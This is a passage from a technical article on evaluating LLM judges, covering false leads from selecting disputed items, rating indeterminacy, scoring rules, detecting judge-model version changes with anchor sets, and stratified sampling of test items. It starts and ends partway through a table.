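| Commit messages, why | 200 | 0.63 | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Commit messages, what | 180 | 0.15 | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.04 |

People did better than GPT-4 at rating how well commit messages explained what had changed, even on the disputed messages. GPT-4 did better at rating how well they explained why the change was made, but most of its lead disappeared once each person was also compared with a median. GPT-4-turbo, however, stayed well ahead of people on all three measures when rating the content adequacy of code summaries.

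He and colleagues then tested human ratings in the same way. They set aside one of the three ratings for each summary, scored it as if it had come from a judge, and counted the summary as disputed if the other two ratings differed. They repeated this for each of the three ratings. The human ratings led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two ratings. GPT-4-turbo's lead is therefore no evidence that it judges better than people, since an ordinary rater gets a larger one.

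### How the selection creates a false lead

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each pass or fail the same 100 answers about boilers. Each answer has a correct verdict, and each reader gives that verdict 80% of the time. The readers make mistakes independently.

Ana and Ben will disagree on about 32 answers. Only one of them is right on each, so each is right about half the time. Cara's verdicts had no effect on which answers we picked, so she is still right on 80% of them, or about 26. She looks like a much better reader than Ana or Ben, although all three are equally good. If we had picked the answers on which Ana and Cara disagree, Ben would have looked best.

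When evaluators pick items by human disagreement, the judge is in Cara's position. A judge that is right on only 65% of answers is less accurate than all three readers, but it would get about 21 of those 32 right, while Ana and Ben would average 16.

The same thing happens with scores from 1 to 5. If three readers give an answer a 2, a 3 and a 4, the pooled label is 3, and a judge that gives every answer a 3 matches it exactly. The readers who gave a 2 and a 4 each miss by 1.5 points when compared with the median of the other two scores. A judge that rarely leaves the middle of the scale can therefore do very well on the answers that readers disagree about most.

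### Selecting with one panel and scoring with another

The remedy is to have one group of people pick the disputed items and another group supply the labels and the human comparison. If Dan and Eve are as good as Ana and Ben, each will be right on 80% of the 32 answers, the same as Cara, so she will no longer falsely appear to be ahead.

A second panel also shows how much of the drop in accuracy on disputed answers comes from harder answers. Suppose 80 of the 100 answers are easy, with each reader right 90% of the time, and 20 are hard, with each reader right 60% of the time. Each reader is then right 84% of the time overall. Ana and Ben disagree on about 24 answers, of which about ten are hard. On those 24, Ana and Ben are right half the time, while the second panel, Dan and Eve, are right 78% of the time. So six points of Ana and Ben's 34-point drop come from harder answers, and the other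 28 come from selecting answers on which they disagreed.

He and colleagues did this with the commit messages, which six people had rated. Three of the six sorted the messages by consensus, and the other three supplied the pooled label and the human comparison. The researchers averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. On disputed messages, GPT-4's lead in judging the explanation for a change shrank to 0.03. In another check, five people sorted the messages and supplied the label, and the researchers compared GPT-4 and the sixth person with that label. The sixth person led by 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.12.

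GPT-4 therefore agreed with the panel about as well as another person would have, even on messages that people disputed. This result is useful to a team deciding whether to replace one of its raters, but it doesn't show that either GPT-4 or the sixth person was right.

Only the disputed items need six ratings. Three people can label the whole batch, and three others can label the items on which the first three disagreed. For a supplement of 91 disputed answers, the second panel's work would take about four and a half hours in total, at a minute per rating. A team with only three ratings per item can still estimate the size of the false lead by scoring each person as if they were the judge, as He and colleagues did.

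The panel that picks the disputed items and the panel that labels them must come from the same pool of people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average rating of three experts, depending on which quality was rated, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with the average rating of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, and the experts' average predicted theirs no better than the judge did. If crowdworkers picked the disputed summaries and experts labelled them, an evaluator couldn't separate the effect of the selection from the effect of changing panels.

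### Unanimous items are still a real test

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two systems that combine several verdicts from GPT-5.4-mini. Even when all three people gave a summary the same score for content adequacy, the five newer judges' alphas with that score were only 0.52 to 0.68. For summaries with unanimous scores, the alphas ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 for fluency and from −0.28 to 0.55 for conciseness. For commit messages with unanimous scores for explaining what changed, the alphas ranged from 0.69 to 0.81.

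Choosing items on which people all agreed raises their alpha to 1.00, just as choosing disputed items lowers it, so 1.00 is too high a standard. In the first boiler example, Ana, Ben and Cara all agree on about 52 answers, but an equally good fourth reader would match their verdict on only 79% of those. When He and colleagues used five people to identify the unanimous commit messages, the sixth person's alpha with them was 0.93 on what had changed and 0.76 on why. GPT-4 still did significantly worse than that person. On readability, a similar check cut Mistral Large's shortfall on high-consensus code from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

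A constant one-point error or a lopsided mix of scores also lowers alpha, so a low figure on unanimous items doesn't always mean the judge confuses good work with bad. On commit messages with unanimous scores for explaining why a change was made, the newer judges' alphas ranged from −0.33 to 0.30, which He and colleagues attribute partly to skewed scores. The team should read the mismatches before rejecting a judge.

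### When more than one verdict is reasonable

The examples with Ana and Ben assume that every answer has a correct verdict. But "It should get through another winter, though older boilers do sometimes break down" may have no single correct verdict under the rubric. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy.

Suppose three out of ten readers find only "pass" reasonable, three find only "fail" reasonable, and four find both reasonable. If the rating form allows only one verdict, the vote is 7–3 for passing when those four all choose "pass" and 7–3 for failing when they all choose "fail". A judge that also accepts both verdicts could choose the other one, and the pooled label would count it as wrong. The votes alone don't show whether any readers accepted both verdicts, because seven readers who accept only "pass" and three who accept only "fail" would also vote 7–3.

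If readers tick every verdict they find reasonable instead of choosing one, 70% tick "pass" and 70% tick "fail". Guerdan and colleagues call each reader's ticks a response set. A company that withholds any answer that at least half of readers could reasonably fail would withhold this one, whichever verdict most readers chose when they had to pick one.

The researchers tested how much this matters by running eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They gave each model every item ten times with a forced choice and ten times with the option to select every reasonable answer. For each measure of agreement with people, they took the judge that scored best and checked how well it did at two practical jobs, filtering out unwanted text and estimating how common a property was.

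On the toxicity task, forced-choice agreement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight. When the judges were scored against response sets instead, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. Across the tasks, a measure based on response sets picked better judges than the forced-choice measures did. It did almost as well when only 100 items had both forced-choice and response-set ratings, because those were enough to estimate how people resolve ties.

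The main weakness of this study is that the researchers modelled people's response sets instead of collecting them. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this probability over the range they had measured in the models. For the fluency of summaries, the values for just three of the judges ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. When the assumed value for people was below about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the judge with the full distribution of forced choices worked almost as well as using response sets. The 30% figure is therefore a possible loss from using forced choices, rather than a typical one.

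A simple fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell readers to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that readers' response sets can be worked out from their choices only if the form specifies how to answer in such cases.

### Four ways to score a disputed item

Suppose five readers give a boiler answer scores of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and the judge gives it a 2. The usual rules treat this verdict quite differently:

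| Scoring rule | The judge is compared with | Result for the judge's 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled label | The median, 3 | Wrong |
| Distribution | 40% twos and 60% threes | Depends on how its scores vary over repeated runs |
| Acceptable set | 2 or 3 | Right |
| Consensus weight | Each reader's score | As good as a typical reader, but the item counts for less |

On disputed items, a pooled label can change with the panel. If 60% of all readers would pass an answer, a random panel of five will fail it by majority vote about 32% of the time. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MNLI items in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* According to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), they had chosen items where the original five labels were split, for example three to two, or where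 models had disagreed with the majority. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 30% of the MNLI items. A judge that always matched the majority of 100 people would have scored only 75% on the SNLI items and 70% on the MNLI items against the original labels.

This also affects how to read scores that fall as human disagreement rises. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The judge matched the winning score more often when more people had chosen it. Some of that is arithmetic, because when only two of the five people chose the winning score, a sixth person might match it only about 40% of the time.

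Comparing distributions of scores avoids having to choose one score as correct. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) compares the share of people who gave each score with the probability the judge assigns to that score. A common measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 60% of people pass an answer, the divergence is 0 for a judge with a 60% chance of passing it, 0.09 for one with a 90% chance, and 0.24 for one that always passes it.

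Five ratings of an answer give only a rough estimate of how ratings would be distributed among all readers. If 60% of all readers would pass the answer, the pass rate among five of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With 100, the standard error is five points, but few teams can afford that many readers.

Elangovan and colleagues therefore put all items with the same median score in one bin and compare the human and judge score distributions for the whole bin. They acknowledge that this can hide errors on individual items. Suppose three readers score one answer 3, 3 and 4, and another 2, 3 and 3. If three runs of the judge score the first answer 2, 3 and 3, and the second 3, 3 and 4, the two distributions for the bin are identical, although the judge has ranked the answers in the wrong order.

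A set of acceptable scores works best for catching verdicts that nobody would defend. If readers accept a 2 or a 3 for the boiler answer and the judge gives it a 5, the judge is wrong. Wide sets make the test too lenient. If 2, 3 and 4 are acceptable for most disputed answers, a judge that always gives a 3 will get nearly all of them right. A team using these sets should also record which acceptable score the judge chooses, since a judge that always chooses the lowest one is probably too strict.

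The consensus weight comes from He and colleagues, who wanted a single score for ranking judges. For each item, they calculate C, the average distance between two people's scores, D, the average distance between the judge's score and a person's, and R, the average distance between a random score and a person's. The random scores have the same overall frequencies as the human ones. The weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative, and the total score is:

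HCA = Σw(R − D) / Σw(R − C)

Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA) is 0 for a judge whose scores are no closer to people's scores than random ones are, and 1 for a judge whose scores are as close to people's scores as those are to one another. In the researchers' example, all five scores are equally common. An item that people scored 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one they scored 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67. An item they scored 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0 because their scores were further from one another than from random scores. A judge that gives each of the first two items a 4 has an HCA of 0.60.

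This weighting is a sensible way to rank judges, but it shows little about disputed items because they hardly count. For the content adequacy of Java summaries, the unanimous half of the items carried 88% of the weight and the low-consensus items carried almost none. For commit messages rated for explaining why the change was made, the low-consensus half carried 17%.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

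A team may only need to know whether a judge can take one person's place on a panel. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets aside each person in turn and tests whether the judge or that person agrees better with the rest. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the idea for datasets where different people rated different items. For each item, their test replaces one human rating with the judge's and compares the panel's alpha before and after. By default, the judge passes if the test can rule out an increase of more than 10% in the panel's disagreement. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt and 95 with the best prompt for each case. The test often needed only about 100 items.

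A test like this doesn't work if it includes only disputed items. Suppose three readers split 2–1 on every answer, so one of the three pairs agrees. If a coin flip replaces a randomly chosen reader's verdict, it removes the dissenter one time in three, and then makes the panel unanimous half the time. Otherwise the panel still splits 2–1. On average, the share of pairs that agree rises from 33% to 44%, so the coin passes the test.

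Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only if people's alpha is at least 0.2. Every low-consensus group of code summaries falls below that level, as does the low-consensus group for readability. A team should therefore run the test on a random sample of its workload, where disputed items appear at their natural rate.

Disputed items can still help a team choose between two judges. Human disagreement alone decided which items went into the set, so both judges are in Cara's position. But which judge does better can depend on the human ratings used as the reference. On the news summaries whose relevance people disputed most, Elangovan and colleagues found that Mistral Large's scores correlated better than Claude 3 Sonnet's with the human median (0.42 against 0.36), but slightly worse with a single person's ratings (0.19 against 0.22). If the ranking changes with the reference like this,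 the team should choose the judge that makes fewer mistakes on unanimous items.

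## Which items move when the judge model changes

Providers release new models and withdraw old ones, and a judge that runs on a provider's servers may change without notice. Suppose a team's judge passed 70% of a company's boiler answers in March, the provider replaced the model, and the new version passed 62% in April. The team can have the new version rescore some of March's answers, but whether this reveals a change in the judge depends on which answers the team saved.

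### Why verdicts move near the cut

If the judge only passes or fails answers, the line-and-cut model implies that answers near the cut are the better ones to save. In the formula for the chance of a pass, a(θ − b) is the log-odds of passing, measured in logits. A 50% chance is 0 logits, and a 98% chance is about 3.9. If the new version is stricter by half a logit on every answer, the pass rate falls from 50% to 38% for an answer at the cut, but only from 98% to 96.7% for one far from it.

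Verdicts on clear answers also vary less from run to run, which makes a small drop easier to notice, but not by enough to make up for how little their pass rates move. A shift of s logits changes the chance of a pass, p, by about p(1 − p)s, and a single verdict has a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the squared rate of change by the variance gives p(1 − p), the measure of information used earlier to compare test items. By that measure, one verdict on the answer with a 50% chance of passing gives as much information as about 13 verdicts on the answer with a 98% chance.

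To detect the half-logit shift four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team would need about 250 verdicts from each version on answers at the old cut. On answers that the old version passed 98% of the time, it would need about 2,550. (The ratio is nearer 10 than 13 because the shift brings the clear answers slightly closer to the cut.)

The 50% here is the old judge's pass rate, not how people split. At temperature 0, a judge gives nearly the same verdict every time, so repeating a few boundary items reveals little. Verdicts change only for answers that fall between the old cutoff and the new one, and the team needs many different answers near the cutoff to catch some of them.

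If the judge gives numerical scores and a new version of the judge scores every essay 20 points lower on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the change is as visible in the best and worst essays as in the middling ones. But if the team records only whether each essay reached 600, the change shows only on essays that had scored from 600 to 619.

A five-point scale falls between these cases. If answers are spread evenly between the cutoffs that separate scores, a half-point shift changes about half the scores all along the scale, except at the ends. An answer that already scores 1, for example, can't score lower if the judge becomes stricter.

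### Flips and margins

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how often verdicts flip at different margins. They studied eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Each model compared pairs of answers before and after the researchers added an irrelevant cue, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. For most cues, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Each 0.1 increase in probability roughly halved the odds of a flip (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.48).

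Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone or attaching a fake citation to it flipped even confident verdicts. The emotional rewrite cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. In the line-and-cut model, a small move of the cut affects only the answers close to it, but a cue that moves an answer several units can carry it across the cut wherever it started. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, so some of these flips may not be errors.

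Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found a similar pattern when they swapped the order of the two answers in 1,850 pairs. Their main judge, JEV, one of these typed decision models, changed its verdict on 46% of the pairs where its confidence had been below 0.6. The rate fell to 22%, 10% and 1.5% in the next three confidence bands, and at 0.9 or above, 3 of 1,293 verdicts changed.

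Not every judge's flips occur mostly at low confidence. All 23 of GPT-6's flips came at a confidence below 0.9, but 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 70% of Qwen3.5's came at 0.9 or above. These four judges wrote their confidence in their replies, and a model can write "0.95" for a verdict it would reverse if the answers were swapped. Before using a judge's stated confidence to find its boundary items, a team should check that most of its flips occur at low confidence.

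Both studies changed the prompt but kept the same judge model. A new model may also give more or less weight to length, tone or citations, so confident verdicts could flip more often than they did in these studies. Lukassen and colleagues' comparison of older and newer LLM judges supports this concern. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the five judges from 2026 marked padded answers down. Beyond the changes expected on a rerun, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two older judges, but at most 6 in 100 for the newer ones.

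A new model can also bring back an old weakness. Adding a claim that most people preferred one answer changed 6% of verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26% and 27% for two decision models built on it. A team that keeps only items near the old judge's cutoff could easily miss such a change, because the affected items may have had wide margins under the old judge.

### How much changes on a rerun

Some verdicts change even when the judge and the prompt stay the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. On 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts, and two of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was between 5% and 10%, depending on the benchmark.

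On the items where Gemini ever changed its verdict, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. That figure doesn't by itself show that the judge is close to guessing on hard items, because Ayyagari identified those items by their flips. If one verdict out of ten differs from the rest, 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 20%. A five–five split gives 56%. Every item in the group must therefore have a disagreement rate of at least 20%, however easy it is. The same objection applies to any study that defines hard items by how often the judge flips on them.

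Lukassen and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they didn't choose their items by flip rate. They sent the same prompts again to five judges from 2026, and all five changed more verdicts on the harder of two sets. In the easier set, where the better answer is usually obvious, the judges picked it 94% to 98% of the time and changed 0.4% to 2.6% of their verdicts. In the harder set, they picked the preferred answer 72% to 80% of the time and changed 1.8% to 9.3% of their verdicts.

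Borderline items are the most likely to get a different verdict when the judge version changes, but also the most likely to change between runs of the same version. If the old and new judges disagree on 8% of saved answers, and two runs of either judge disagree on 5%, most of the 8% is probably noise. The team can measure that noise only by running each version at least twice.

A judge model's noise can change between versions. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 5.2% of verdicts and two runs of Sonnet 4.6 on 3.6%. The two versions also ranked 5 of the 45 pairs of chatbots in opposite orders.

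### Five version changes in one essay audit

Direct evidence on replacement comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of judges on Brazilian school-leaving essays. Its 12 judges scored the same 977 essays three times each, and they included five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider:

| Old version | New version | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
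| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one release and much stricter in the next, so a team can't predict the direction of the next change from the last one. All the models ran on one cloud platform, and changes in the platform's software could have contributed.

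The audit also tested how many essays a team would need to notice these changes. It compared each essay's average score under the old version with its average under the new one. With 20 essays, the comparison detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Differences on single essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so an average over 20 has a standard error of roughly 11 to 23 points. A shift of 133 points stands out against that error, but a shift of 19 points took about 100 essays to detect reliably.

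These essays weren't selected for being near any boundary, but they revealed the shift, as expected with numerical scores. Tracking agreement with human scores worked less well. With 20 essays, it caught the 133-point drop only 77% of the time, and a fall in agreement doesn't show whether the new judge is too strict or too lenient.

Correcting a judge's average score doesn't correct its individual verdicts. Nova Lite scored essays 148 points lower than people did on average. At a pass mark of 600, it failed 56% of all the essays when people had passed them. Adjusting its scores with 100 human-scored essays made the average about right and cut this share to 10%. But the adjusted scores also passed 16% of the essays when people had failed them, so about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong.

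A team should save the judge's scores on a fixed set of items while the old version is still available, because it may not be possible to make the comparison later. The provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the audit, and Ayyagari lost access to an older Gemini model in the same way.

### Changes of origin, order and resolution

A judge can change in ways other than a shift in its average score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change. A change of origin moves every item's score up or down by the same amount. A change of order makes some items swap ranks because the judge now weighs their qualities differently. A change of resolution leaves the judge less able to tell items apart.

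The boiler example shows which items reveal each change. As in the earlier table, the old judge weighs doubt and usefulness equally, with its cut at 0. Its sharpness is 2. The new version either raises its cut by 0.25, puts 80% of the weight on doubt, or drops to a sharpness of 0.5. The chances of a pass are:

| Answer (doubt, usefulness) | Old judge | Higher cut | More weight on doubt | Less sharp |
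|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pass (2, 2) | 98% | 97% | 98% | 73% |
| Clear fail (−2, −2) | 2% | 1% | 2% | 27% |
| Middling on both (0, 0) | 50% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Only caveats (2, −2) | 50% | 38% | 92% | 50% |

The result for the middling answer changes when the judge's passing threshold rises, but not when the judge weighs qualities differently or gets worse at telling good answers from bad. The result for the answer made only of caveats changes with both the threshold and the weights, because one of its two qualities raises its score and the other lowers it. Results for clear items hardly change when the threshold rises, but they are the only ones that change when the judge gets worse at telling good answers from bad. A tester who used only boundary items could therefore miss that a judge had nearly lost this ability.

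Zhang and Yang collected 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences and had successive versions of several judges score them. They used 48 of the proposals (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 natural) as anchors, meaning fixed items for comparing versions. They then checked most of the results on 220 or 300 other proposals.

The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, divided by the typical spread within each group.

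| Old and new judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 3.52 → 3.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → Pro | 0.42 more lenient | not tested | 1.78 → 2.12 |

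Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, so its scores no longer carried much information. That matters more than the rise in its average score, which alone would suggest a more lenient judge. The problem was not visible in the written explanations, which were specific to each proposal. When the researchers asked the model only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones, so the fault was in how it turned its assessment into a number.

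Rewording the scoring instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model still distinguished good code from bad in a separate test. Teams therefore have to test a new version with their own prompt and kind of text. The anchors also need to include clearly good and clearly bad items, because the new judge would have looked excellent if every anchor had deserved about the score that Mistral kept giving.

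Gemma's average shift was small because larger changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. Zhang and Yang treat this as a change in how Gemma ranks the proposals.

The reversal alone doesn't prove that the new judge ranks the proposals differently, because a judge that starts using a wider range of scores would also mark weak proposals down and strong ones up without reordering any. Gemma 3 had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, so this probably explains some of the change. Kendall's tau is better evidence of reordering. It was 0.70 between two runs of Gemma 3 on the pool and 0.82 between two runs of Gemma 4, but only 0.51 between the two models.

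The change also seems to be an improvement. Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with reviewers' ratings of the proposals' soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open judges. If a team had kept Gemma 3 because Gemma 4 ranked proposals differently, it would have been using the less accurate judge.

The new version of Qwen mainly shifted the whole scale, scoring weak, middling and strong proposals more leniently. Even so, 37% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. Most of this was noise, because rerunning the same version changed 24% to 29% of them. Zhang and Yang attribute about 12 percentage points to the new version.

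### Why anchors can misstate the size of a shift

Gemma's shift shrank from 0.30 on the anchors to 0.11 on the wider pool, where its 95% interval includes zero. When a shift varies with quality, its average depends on the mix of items. The figures above would average about 0.06 stricter if the pool's weak, middling and strong proposals counted equally, and 0.24 stricter if half the proposals were weak and the rest were split evenly between middling and strong. Adding flawed items to an anchor set can exaggerate a shift like this one.

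By contrast, the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 had a larger effect on the pool than on the anchors. One version gave a score of 6 or higher and the other a score below 6 on 33% of the pool, compared with 12.5% of the anchors. This may be because more of the pool was close to 6, as expected if the anchors included proposals chosen for being plainly clean or plainly flawed.

Anchor items chosen by kind (clear, borderline or edge-case) help a team detect whether a judge has changed and in what way. To estimate how much scores will move in actual use, the team needs to score a random sample of its workload with both versions of the judge.

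### A check before replacing the judge

Zhang and Yang turn these distinctions into a check that takes about 200 calls to the judges. The team asks these questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell items apart? | More than half of its scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't use it |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree on the order less than either agrees with its own rerun | Rescore the items, or keep the old judge |
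| Has only the level moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail verdicts | Adjust the scores using the anchors |

The order is sensible because once a judge gives two answers the same score, no adjustment to those scores can recover the difference between them. The count of identical scores is a more dependable sign of this fault than separation is. When the researchers resampled the anchors, Mistral's separation fell below 0.30 only about half the time, although its scores were obviously unusable.

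The check for a changed order is less convincing. On the anchors, tau was 0.85 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and reruns of each gave 0.89 and 0.92. By the rule in the table, the team should rescore its items. Zhang and Yang applied the tests for separation and pass-or-fail disagreement but not the one for order, and concluded that this pair needed only an adjustment. Almost any real change in a judge will push tau slightly below the rerun figure, so a team would do better to decide in advance how large a drop matters.

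For the GPT pair, the adjustment cut pass-or-fail disagreement on the pool from 33% to 19%. It used the anchors to map old scores to new ones while preserving their order. For Gemma, every mapping tried predicted the new scores less accurately than the unadjusted old scores did. The researchers set the thresholds after seeing some of the results, so only the GPT and DeepSeek pairs were independent tests.

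### Has the judge changed or the product?

The company's pass rate may also have fallen from 70% to 62% because its chatbot got worse. Scores on new answers depend on both the chatbot and the judge, so the company can't use them to tell which one changed. It can instead have the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers. If those scores fall, the chatbot can't be responsible for the drop.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitoring system based on this principle. After every few new answers, the judge rescores one item from an anchor set with fixed human labels. An alarm based on the anchors points to a change in the judge, while one based on new answers can mean that either the product or the judge has changed.

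Checking every day for a significant difference would produce too many alarms, because each check is another chance to be misled by noise. In Li's simulations, repeated use of an ordinary significance test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. The proposed test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake each time the judge rescores an anchor:

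new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(q − g))

Here g is the current gap between the judge's score and the human label, q is the average gap before monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. If the judge becomes harsher, g tends to fall below q and the stake grows. A separate bet with the sign reversed checks whether the judge has become more lenient.

If nothing has changed, the expected stake stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li's first dataset has five rated qualities and therefore ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

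Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer model from a smaller class. The change raised most scores by 2 to 7 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 anchors and a rescoring after every fifth answer, the system detected the new judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection fell to 4 of 60 runs on each with 50 anchors and a rescoring after every twentieth answer.

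The system never attributed this change to the product, but that mistake was unlikely because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores of both new answers and anchors. If the product alarm goes off first, the system waits to see whether the anchors also raise an alarm before attributing the drop to the product. With a wait of 300 answers, it correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 runs on summaries. With a wait of 50, it attributed the drop to the product in 29 of the 120 runs on chatbot answers.

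Too few anchor readings can lead a team to blame the wrong thing, which can be worse than missing a change. In a simulation where the judge's scores fell by 25 points out of 100, the system with a sparse set of 50 anchors wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The product alarm had gone off about 300 answers before the anchors revealed the change in the judge. With 200 anchors and more frequent rescoring, the system never made this error. How many anchors of each kind a team needs depends on the smallest change it wants to catch.

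The system also gives only one verdict when both the judge and the product have changed. In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse, and the system was designed to report a change in the judge. This is reasonable, since a product alarm based on a changed judge can't be trusted, but the team still has to check the product again after recalibrating the judge.

Li's judges gave numerical scores, so any kind of anchor could reveal a uniform shift. With a judge that only passes or fails answers, clear anchors would need about ten times as many readings as anchors near the pass/fail cut to reveal the half-logit shift described earlier.

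Saved scores from the old judge would be enough to reveal a change. Human labels are needed to tell whether the change was an improvement, and they are most useful on clear items, where a new mismatch with the label is plainly the new judge's mistake.

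## How to set the proportions

A team that can label 200 boiler answers has to decide how many should be clear, borderline and edge-case items. The best mix depends on whether the team wants to estimate the judge's accuracy on the whole workload, describe how the judge handles each kind of answer, or detect when it changes.

Suppose clear items make up 80% of the workload, borderline items 15% and edge cases 5%. If the judge is right on 97% of the clear items, 65% of the borderline items and 85% of the edge cases, its accuracy on the whole workload is 91.6%. For borderline items, "right" means matching the pooled label of a panel that didn't select the items.

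### Weighting each stratum by its share

The team treats each kind of answer as a stratum and draws items at random within it. To estimate accuracy on the whole workload, it multiplies each stratum's measured accuracy, p, by that stratum's share of the workload, W, and adds the results:

Estimated accuracy = ΣWp

Suppose the team labels 121 clear items, 63 borderline items and 16 edge cases, and the judge gets 117, 41 and 14 of them right. The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 117/121 + 0.15 × 41/63 + 0.05 × 14/16, or 91.5%. The unweighted score is 172 out of 200, or 86%. If each type made up a third of the items, the unweighted score would average 82.3%, more than nine points below the true figure.

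With the right weights, any mix gives the right answer on average. The mix affects only how far a single estimate is likely to miss. If n is the number of items from each stratum, the variance of the estimate is:

Variance = ΣW²p(1 − p)/n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Boundary items have the largest p(1 − p), but clear items account for a large share of the overall estimate, so sampling too few of them raises the standard error. With 10 clear items, 150 boundary items and 40 edge cases, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, more than twice that of a random sample of 200. One mistake on a clear item would then lower the overall estimate by eight percentage points.

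### Neyman allocation

The mix with the smallest variance samples each stratum in proportion to its share times its standard deviation, S, which is √(p(1 − p)) for right-or-wrong results. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman and to William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977). For 200 items, the number from each stratum is:

n = 200 × WS / ΣWS

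| Stratum | W | S | WS | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.80 | 0.171 | 0.136 | 121 |
| Boundary | 0.15 | 0.477 | 0.072 | 63 |
| Edge | 0.05 | 0.357 | 0.018 | 16 |

For this set, the team samples boundary items at 2.8 times the rate of clear ones because their standard deviation (S) is 2.8 times as large. A rough estimate of the judge's accuracy on boundary items is enough, because S only falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as accuracy rises from 50% to 80%.

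The next table compares the standard errors of this mix and others, in percentage points. Weights are applied to every mix except the random sample, which doesn't need them.

| Mix (clear, boundary, edge) | Whole workload | Clear | Boundary | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
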